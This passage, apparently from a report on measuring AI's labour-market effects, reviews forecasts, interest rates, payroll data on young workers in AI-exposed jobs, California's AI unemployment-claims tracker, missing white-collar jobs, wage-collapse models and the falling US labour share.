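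METR's work at Anthropic suggests a partial solution. Outside researchers could examine a company's private data and publish their conclusions, with the right to say when the company has removed something important. Readers would still have to trust the researchers about the parts they can't see.

### What forecasters expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

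A 0.7% cut in the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs would be 1.1 million jobs, or about 31,000 a month over three years, which is a quarter of the margin of error on the monthly job count. The executives were describing their own firms, so their forecast would be wrong if AI mostly affected jobs through firms closing or new ones opening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a far larger effect, saying that AI could push unemployment to 20%.

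AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions describe nearly the same situation. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. Cremer and Whittlestone say that such surveys can't show which experts are right or what would change their minds, and that few respondents have training in forecasting.

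Forecasts of explosive growth are easier to check if they specify what should happen on the way. The Stanford lab tracks 12 such indicators for the US. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong ones was the share of income going to capital, which would approach 100% if machines replaced most labour. But this share has been rising since long before modern AI, so its continued rise is weak evidence of AI's effect. Growth in total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital don't explain, was in line with recent years.

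### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices offer a forecast from people with money at stake. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for this is

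r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people became sure of 10% growth, it would be 11%. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because there is little point in saving for a future one may not live to see. A rise therefore wouldn't show whether markets expected AI to help people or harm them.

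Bond prices update within seconds, but the cause of a change is hard to identify. If investors saw a 20% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expected 2%, average expected growth would be 3.6%, and interest rates would rise by only 1.6 points. Government borrowing or a rush to finance data centers could cause a similar rise. Markets may also be wrong, since an investor who foresees transformative AI might wait years for others to agree.

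The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth, which is a more serious problem for measuring welfare. Workers may save more if they fear losing their jobs, and so may the owners of AI companies if they can't spend their gains as fast as they earn them. Both would push interest rates down. If output grew while wages fell, which is when a warning matters most, rates could then rise only slightly or even fall.

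In early evidence from 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 instead of rising as predicted. In the standard model, this fall means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could also mean they expected the gains to go to a few people.

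## Hiring, employment and unemployment claims

A company that needs fewer people usually cuts hiring first. Suppose a firm employs 100 customer service agents, two of them leave each month, and a chatbot begins to handle a tenth of the calls. If the firm doesn't replace the agents who leave, it will have 90 after five months, without paying severance or frightening the agents it wants to keep. But if the chatbot took over 40% of the calls in those five months, the firm would also have to lay off 30 people. The gap between the fall in hiring and the layoffs therefore depends on how quickly the need for staff falls compared with ordinary turnover. In a very fast transformation there might be hardly any gap, especially since people quit less when other jobs are hard to find.

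### Why the unemployment rate moves last

The unemployment rate depends both on how many people lose jobs and on how quickly the unemployed find new ones. If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed find work, the rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 24% of unemployed people find one (f). Unemployment is then 4%. Out of 1,000 people in the workforce, 960 have jobs and 40 are looking, and each month about ten lose a job and about ten find one. If layoffs raise s to 1.2%, the number of people losing their jobs immediately rises by a fifth, which should be easy to see in unemployment claims. The unemployment rate rises by only 0.19 percentage points in the first month, just under the 0.21 required for a statistically significant change in the household survey, and then rises slowly towards 4.8%.

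Falling hiring can also leave the unemployment rate unchanged if layoffs fall too. If 0.8% of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 19.2% of unemployed people find one (f), unemployment is still 4%, but the average search for work takes 5.2 months instead of 4.2. The US has looked somewhat like this since 2022, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. It is hardest on people who don't have a job yet.

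The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, so it can fall without anyone finding a job. If 40 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed and ten of them give up, the rate drops from 4% to about 3% (30 out of 990). A graduate who starts another degree after months of rejections lowers the rate in the same way. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and that figure leaves out those who had stopped searching. The share of an age group that has a job is a useful check because it counts everyone in the group, though it also falls when more young people choose to study.

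### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI may already be reducing hiring is the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised it with data up to June. They track a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, monthly from January 2021. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and they fill many of these gaps with the title the same person held in another month.

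They then give each occupation an AI exposure score. Their main score, from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time or less, according to GPT-4's ratings. A second score uses records of how often people give an occupation's tasks to Anthropic's model Claude. The researchers rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups.

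Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 compared with 110, if both started at 100). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gives 15%. Earlier versions of the study emphasized a 13% decline, but that figure was adjusted for conditions at each firm, so comparing it with the 19% would overstate how much the gap has grown.

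Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This makes some other explanations less likely. For instance, a slump in demand for software should also hurt experienced programmers.

A decline of this size among young workers barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly. About 57% of them were in the exposed jobs. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by less than half a percent, spread over more than three years. Total employment at the firms in the study rose by about 6% over the period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs to AI.

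The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. After 2022, the rate at which firms hired young people into exposed jobs fell relative to the rate for the least exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs also fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, whereas it would have risen if firms had been pushing them out.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), measures AI exposure by college major instead of occupation, so it can include graduates who were never hired and have no occupation on record. It finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most exposed majors. Their earnings also fell, partly because some moved to lower-paying sectors.

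### The researchers' own cautions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they give three patterns in their results as reasons for caution.

Employment in AI-exposed and unexposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Since mid-2020, this relative employment has fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, returning the two groups to roughly their 2018–19 position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came later. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it has continued for more than three years since.

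Accounting for education shrinks the gap. The table shows how much young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Relative change, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
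| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three adjustments, the 95% range runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3, so it no longer excludes zero. Which estimate to believe depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the adjustment is right and AI's effect is at most about half of what the raw figures suggest. But language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If that is why firms hire fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs also diverge among occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

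Finally, national data show a much weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the confidence interval includes zero. ADP data show a 13.2-point relative fall over the same period. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar falls, of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows a large relative gain for exposed jobs. Young people who couldn't get jobs at software firms and banks may have found similar work in hospitals and government offices. Some would still be worse off, but the loss would be much smaller than the 19% figure suggests. The Census Bureau also changed the survey's weighting in 2024, which may explain some of the difference.

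Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the estimates adjusted for conditions at each firm now depend more on modelling choices than before.

### Other explanations

The table suggests that rising interest rates, the main rival explanation for the timing, account for almost none of the gap. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, that measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology firms. The gap also kept growing after rates levelled off and began to fall, which is better evidence against the interest rate explanation.

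Pandemic over-hiring by technology firms doesn't explain much of the gap either. Leaving those firms out makes the estimated decline only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it.

Evidence on remote work is more divided. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who use online professional profiles and job advertisements, find that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to ADP data and still found that exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found the divergence in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams identify junior workers differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

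The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. Chandar reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish registers, found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not. Their employment data are much more complete than ADP's. But they measured adoption by asking workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, which is a much weaker form of adoption than reorganising a department around it. Chandar also suggests that institutional differences between Denmark and the United States could matter. And the comparison would miss any effect shared by both groups of firms, such as both hiring less because they expected AI to improve.

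The American household survey shows that unemployment has risen no faster among workers in occupations exposed to AI than among others. This is good evidence against large-scale layoffs, but much weaker evidence against a fall in hiring. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked has no recorded occupation, and a computer science graduate whose last job was in a café counts as a café worker. Weak hiring of programmers could therefore raise measured unemployment in an occupation with little exposure to AI.

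Exposure scores are another source of error. A Brookings review notes that the scores aren't fully consistent. Several clerical jobs, for instance, rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much they depend on immigrants or how tariffs affect them, and no study has adjusted for every such difference. However, the divergence among young workers appears with all five alternative scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried, so the choice of score probably isn't the cause.

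Researchers lack reliable data on which firms use AI and for what. ADP removes firms' names before sharing its records, so the researchers can't link those records to AI use. They compared states instead, and found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell most where people use Claude most. However, high-use states may differ in other ways. Chandar suggests an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms. Because the discounts would be unrelated to firms' finances or hiring plans, a later difference in hiring could be attributed to AI.

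### California's unemployment claims

California is the first state to track unemployment claims by AI exposure. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, describe how the tracker works:

1. A worker loses her job and applies for unemployment insurance.
2. On the application she picks her occupation from a list. Nobody checks her answer.
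3. The tracker gives her the exposure score of that occupation. It uses both the Eloundou score and one that reflects actual use of Claude.
4. If the score is in the top quarter, her claim counts as highly exposed. Customer service representatives and software developers are in this group, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.
5. The tracker adds up each month's claims and averages the last three months.

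Averaging removes some noise but delays the signal. If monthly claims rise by 3,000 and stay at the new level, a three-month average rises by 1,000 in the first month and doesn't show the full increase until the third.

The figures for October 2026 came out on 12 November, less than two weeks after the month ended, and include claimants' age, education, industry and region.

The first report, in June 2026, found no surge in claims from exposed workers across the state. Their share of all claims was 27.8% in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase over the pre-pandemic level. Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs, they rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco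 Bay Area rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and also stayed high.

Most of that increase probably had little to do with AI. Claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's release, while technology firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of claimants began to rise before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic less easily explains why claims remain high in 2026. Hyman and colleagues consider AI a plausible part of the reason but say they can't tell from their data.

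The researchers also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs plausibly due to AI. They picked six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts, took the planned dates from the legally required layoff notices, and looked at claims from those employers' staff. Claims had been about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers. After allowing for normal turnover, about 58% of the people affected filed a claim within ten weeks. This shows that the tracker can detect layoffs in exposed jobs, but not that AI caused them, because the researchers' only evidence of the cause was company statements and press coverage.

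### What seasonal adjustment changes

Unemployment claims follow a yearly cycle because many industries hire and lay off workers at the same times each year. Seasonal adjustment removes this pattern, leaving the unusual changes. For example, if claims normally fall by 6% in a certain month and this year they fall by 4.4%, the adjusted figure rises by about 1.7% (0.956 / 0.94 = 1.017).

California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the raw three-month average of claims from highly exposed workers fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 using the Eloundou score, and from 71,800 to 65,300 (9%) using the Claude score. After seasonal adjustment, however, claims from exposed workers rose modestly, so the raw figures alone would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

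In October the adjusted three-month average fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 on the Eloundou score and from 65,800 to 64,500 on the Claude score. The fall of 700 on the Eloundou score means that claims in October were about 2,100 lower than in July, apart from any revisions. These adjusted figures are not comparable with the raw ones from the summer. October's 49,800 is nearly 6% below the raw 52,800 that the Lab published for July, but part of that difference may be the ordinary yearly cycle.

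Seasonal adjustment also works only if the past is a good guide to what is normal. If firms began making AI-related cuts every January, when their new budgets start, the method would gradually treat them as seasonal and remove part of them from the adjusted figures.

The California Policy Lab judged all four monthly changes from July to October to be within the normal range. The largest increase was in July, when the Claude-based average rose by 2,200 claims, or 3.1%. If 58% of laid-off workers file, a lasting increase of that size would mean about 3,800 more layoffs a month in exposed jobs. The tracker could therefore miss a fairly serious deterioration at first, though not for long if layoffs kept rising.

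### Why claims miss people who were never hired

The larger problem is that claims data and the payroll study measure different things. If California's employers laid off an extra 5,000 people from highly exposed jobs in one month, a 58% filing rate would add 2,900 claims, or about 6% of the current level. If they instead decided not to hire 5,000 graduates, the number of new claims might not change. People who have never had a job can't claim unemployment benefits, and many young people who have worked haven't earned enough to qualify.

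Hyman and colleagues find no unusual rise in unemployment claims among young people from exposed occupations, which they say is unsurprising because young people are less likely to claim. The tracker's charts leave out everyone under 26, the age group with the clearest decline in the payroll data, because people that young file too few claims to give a steady line. A stable claims figure is therefore only weak evidence that young workers are doing well.

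Weak hiring can still raise claims. Many people who lose their jobs find another quickly and never file. When hiring slows, fewer of them find work in time, so claims can rise even if layoffs don't. This may be part of what happened to California's graduates. A rise in claims from exposed workers therefore wouldn't prove that layoffs had increased.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Hires that never happen leave no record, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and a non-profit called RAISE US did this for white-collar work in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) report the main result in *1m+ missing jobs*. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen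 by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people who were never hired rather than to layoffs.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, the estimate falls by about 0.7 million. Slower growth in the working-age population could easily make that much difference. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute's earlier summary, *Rough time for office workers* (2026), dates the decline in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, which is too early for AI to have started it.

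The report's figures on job advertisements bear more directly on junior workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This agrees with the payroll study, though the average includes the unusual hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group has some reason to find AI job losses because it was set up to deal with them, and companies that sell AI have some reason to want people to see it as powerful. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, but they are another reason to check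 it against other data.

### When companies blame AI

Company announcements, unlike the statistics, give a reason for job cuts, but that reason is not very reliable. Brookings notes that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how they will save money with AI, and a layoff is an easy answer. SIEPR adds that some firms seem to be cutting staff to pay for AI investments. In that case AI is a cause of the layoffs, although no AI system is doing the work of the people who left.

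Some employers may have the opposite incentive and keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity or trouble with unions. Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other, so a count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI could be too high or too low. The count may also rise only because the explanation has become fashionable.

Layoff announcements, like unemployment claims, miss jobs that firms decide not to fill. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. A firm that leaves 50 junior posts unfilled has no reason to announce it.

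### Dating the signal

| Evidence | Apparent start | Reported | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young workers in exposed jobs | Late 2022, or 2024 after adjustments | August 2025 | Whether AI, education or remote work is the cause |
| More claims from exposed graduates in California | Early 2023 | June 2026 | How much is left over from the pandemic hiring boom |
| White-collar jobs below trend | Late 2022 or early 2023 | February and November 2026 | How fast these jobs would otherwise have grown |

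The estimated start of the decline in young workers' employment depends on the method. In the raw payroll data, the decline begins soon after ChatGPT's release. But in a February 2026 update that adjusted for the widest set of other factors, it became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. That is plausible, since the AI models of late 2022 could do little office work unaided and few firms were using them.

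If AI's effect began in early 2024, researchers reported it about a year and a half later. If it began in late 2022, they took nearly three years. Both delays are far shorter than the 11 years it took to recognise what Chinese imports had done to factory towns. Payroll records were available within days throughout, so most of the delay came from waiting for a gap to grow large enough to notice and for somebody to look for it by age and occupation.

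More than a year after the first report, the pattern is well established in ADP's data, but its cause and national size are not. The gap may be growing a little more slowly. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.5 points a month, and has since grown by about 0.4 points a month, though rounding alone could explain the difference. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update, young women's employment fell over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where it had on average been growing since ChatGPT's release. Their recent weakness therefore looks more like a generally poor job market than it did before. Young men still show a clear difference, with employment falling 3.1% in the most exposed jobs and rising 1.1% in the least exposed.

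This is already a coincident indicator for people now in their early twenties, because not being hired is itself the harm, but it could still be a leading indicator for everyone older. The Lab sees faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to the age of 34. Some of that would happen even if AI never affected experienced workers, because someone who wasn't hired at 24 in 2023 would be 27 in 2026 and might still be missing from the occupation. A rise in the rate at which people over 30 leave exposed jobs would be a better sign that AI has begun to displace established workers, but payroll records up to June 2026 showed no such rise.

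## Wages, the labour share and household living standards

AI could also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. A fall in average real pay would be the obvious warning sign, but in one economic model pay can rise for years before it collapses, so good wage figures may be less reassuring than they look.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They break all work down into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more computing power than adding up a spreadsheet, although people find walking easy. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and this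 level rises steadily.

When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that are left. Labour becomes less scarce there, which pushes wages down. But firms also invest in more machines. Production needs every kind of task, so the more the machines produce, the more valuable the remaining human tasks become, which pushes wages up. The outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Labour stays scarcer than capital only while

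K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. At Φ = 80% this takes more than 4 units of capital per unit of labour, at 95% more than 19, and at 99% more than 99. If investment falls behind, people compete with machines for the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

If task complexity has no upper limit, some work always remains for people. Wages can then rise forever if the tail of complex tasks is thick enough that human tasks dwindle slowly. The table applies the model's long-run formula to Korinek and Suh's parameter values.

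| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps wages up to a point, because it lets firms use their capital on more tasks. The growth rates illustrate the model and aren't forecasts.

If complexity does have a limit, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of investment can then keep labour scarce. In the baseline AGI simulation, this takes 20 years. Machines can do 61% of tasks at the start and take over about 2% of all tasks each year. Wages rise slightly at first, then begin to collapse around year 14, when machines can do about 88% of tasks. With the paper's parameters, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 units of output at the start to 0.50 at the end, while economic growth settles at 18% a year. If the 20 years began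 in 2026, wages would look healthy until about 2040. In a faster version, with full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three.

Rising wages don't rule out a later fall in wages. In this model, the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers) gives an earlier sign. Suppose machines go from doing 61% of tasks to 80%, and the amount of capital doubles. The wage rises by 19%, but the labour share falls from 66% to 37%. If capital hadn't grown, the wage would have fallen by 56%.

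Nobody knows whether task complexity has a limit. The argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. Korinek and Suh argue that the new jobs people keep inventing don't count against a limit, because they mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of writing, reading and judging text.

The model's results also depend on other assumptions. It assumes that wages don't affect the speed of automation, but Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that high wages are a reason to automate. Workers could then lose much of their share even if complexity has no limit. The baseline also holds general technology constant. If AI speeds up research too, wages can recover and grow quickly after the collapse. Scarce land or minerals would have the opposite effect. If 10% of income goes to them, wages peak after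 about ten years even with unlimited complexity.

Physical work may take longer to automate than office work, so plumbers' wages could hold up while accountants' fall. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects robots that can do any human task to take more than five years, even if AGI arrives soon. A government could also reserve some jobs, such as judging, for people. But in Korinek and Suh's simulation, if automation is held back to maximise wages, the economy eventually loses nearly all of the output it could have had.

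### A falling share with rising pay

The labour share, or workers' compensation divided by income, can fall while pay rises. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $100 an hour and receives $60, a labour share of 60%. Her productivity then rises by 10% and her pay by 4%, while prices stay the same. She now receives $62.40 out of $110, so the labour share has fallen to 56.7%, although she can buy 4% more.

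If pay and output are adjusted for inflation with the same price index, average real pay can fall while productivity grows only if the labour share also falls. The share is therefore worth watching for declines in welfare that happen while output keeps rising. But it can also fall for decades without pay falling, so it would give many false alarms.

The December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly compensation rose by 0.7% over the same year, as in the worked example. This labour share covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, but news reports often describe it as a share of national income, including EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

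The record low in the US labour share follows a long decline. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026).

### What the figure leaves open

Statisticians have to decide which income counts as pay for work. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, gives the example of an Uber driver, whose income pays for both her time and the use of her car, but tax records show only the total. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income divides between labour and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's.

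The treatment of self-employment income makes a large difference to the labour share. In the US accounts for 2019, excluding taxes on production, the share is 57% if all of this income counts as capital income and 65% if all of it counts as labour income. Karabarbounis's method gives 62%. It shows a fall of 6.5 percentage points since 1946, compared with 9.3 for a measure close to the Bureau's. All six versions of the labour share he calculates have fallen over that period.

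Depreciation, the value that equipment loses through wear and age, also affects the measured labour share. The Bureau's measure counts it as income, although nobody can spend it. Suppose total income is 100, depreciation is 15 and workers receive 60, or about 71% of the remaining 85. If depreciation rises to 20 and workers receive the same share of the remaining 80, they get about 56.5. The measured labour share falls by about 3.5 points, even though workers' share of the income people can spend hasn't changed. Software and computers lose value quickly, so heavy investment in AI data centers could lower the measured share in this way.

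Share-based pay can instead inflate the labour share. The national accounts count some stock options as pay when employees exercise them. If an engineer cashes in options worth $500,000 in 2026, the whole sum can count as labour income that year, even if she earned it over five years. A boom in AI company shares could therefore prop up the labour share while most people's pay stagnates.

The first estimate of the labour share comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, and later revisions are about as large as many quarterly changes. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025. In May, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026 and also called it a record low, which implies that the Bureau had raised the earlier figure. Quartz (2026) reports that by June the 54.1% had become 53.7%. A move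 of 0.4 points in one quarter therefore means little.

### Why the share is falling

Karabarbounis thinks technology, especially automation and cheaper computing, is the most plausible cause of the fall in the labour share, though he says this may not be the dominant view among economists. His main argument is that the fall is widespread. The labour share has declined in 13 of the 16 largest economies and in 16 of 20 US industries, and he thinks countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have unrelated reasons for the decline.

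Market power is one alternative to technology as an explanation for a falling labour share. Firms that face less competition can raise prices further above their costs and keep the difference as profit. In a simple version of Karabarbounis's model, raising prices from 10% above cost to 20% above cost cuts a labour share of 60% to 55%, with no change in technology. Employers may also have gained power over wages, or moved labour-intensive production abroad. These explanations overlap, since technology can help a few large firms to dominate their markets.

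The labour share also moves with the business cycle. In most recoveries before 2000, it fell after the recession and rose again late in the expansion. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by economists at the New York Federal Reserve, finds that the fall since the pandemic broadly fits this pattern. It also finds that the wage part of the share fell within industries between 2019 and 2024, rather than because output moved to industries that employ fewer people. The economists saw little evidence that this decline would turn out differently from earlier ones. But they published in June, before the figures for the second and third quarters were available.

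The labour share's latest fall has been unusually fast. *AI, work and the next downturn* (AI, Work and the Economy, 2026), a website that tracks 29 indicators against fixed triggers, reports that the labour share index fell 3.3 points in a year (2017 = 100). That is about 1.9 percentage points of income, or roughly eight years of decline at the average rate since 1996.

Prices explain most of the recent change in the labour share's growth rate, which roughly equals growth in hourly compensation minus growth in productivity and output prices. econjared explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that faster inflation or faster productivity growth can lower the share if pay doesn't keep up. The August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics has the figures for the business sector including farms.

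| Growth | 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Productivity | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Output prices | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Labour share (approximate) | −0.1% | −3.2% |

About three-quarters of the worsening came from faster price rises, most of the rest from slower pay growth, and none from productivity. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect productivity to grow faster. AI could still have played some part, since demand for memory chips has raised prices and weak hiring may be holding down pay. But the record low in workers' share of income is only weak evidence that AI is taking income from them. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

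The third-quarter figures are harder to dismiss because productivity at nonfinancial corporations was 5.0% higher than a year earlier and their profit per unit of output was up 18.7%. But productivity in nonfarm business as a whole grew by only 2.4%. The evidence of an AI effect would be stronger if productivity grew faster than pay for several quarters, mainly in the industries that use AI most.

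AI's effects may also lag behind its use. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow. If these companies later raise prices, they would take more of their customers' income, even if the technology hadn't changed.

### How a lost income reaches a household

Average pay covers only people who are working, so it can rise when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at $25 an hour and ten seniors at $50, for an average of $37.50. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $41.67, although nobody has had a raise. The decline in junior hiring could make wage growth look better than it is.

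Median household income, the income of the household in the middle, is closer to welfare because it includes people without work. Adjusted for prices, it shows whether a typical household can buy more or less than before. It is seriously limited as a warning because the official US figure is annual and comes out in September of the following year. Income lost in January 2027 would first appear in September 2028.

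Median household income can also miss large losses. If the poorest 30% of households lose 15% of their income, the median stays the same. Looking at several points in the income distribution would help with this. The median may also miss young people who can't find work. If a graduate moves back in with her parents, she no longer counts as a separate household, and her parents' income is the same as before. Tracking individuals by age would help show these losses.

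Consumption, or what people actually buy and use, is in some ways a better measure of living standards than income. But it can stay steady for a long time after income falls. Suppose a couple takes home $6,000 a month and spends $5,500, and one of them loses a job that paid $2,500. They have $12,000 in savings and can borrow $6,000 on credit cards. If unemployment benefits pay $1,000 a month for six months, and they don't cut back, their finances develop like this:

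| Months after the job loss | Monthly shortfall | How they cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $1,000 | Half of their savings |
| 7–9 | $2,000 | The rest of their savings |
| 10–12 | $2,000 | Credit cards |
| 13 onwards | $2,000 | Spending cuts or missed payments |

If a couple kept up their spending for a year by drawing on savings and credit cards, data on spending and missed payments would show nothing wrong during that time. Their falling savings and rising card debt would show the problem sooner, though card debt can also rise because people feel confident enough to spend more. Most people would cut back before they ran out of money, and some cut back before they lose any income. If many office workers became afraid of AI, consumption could therefore fall before any job losses, or even if none followed.

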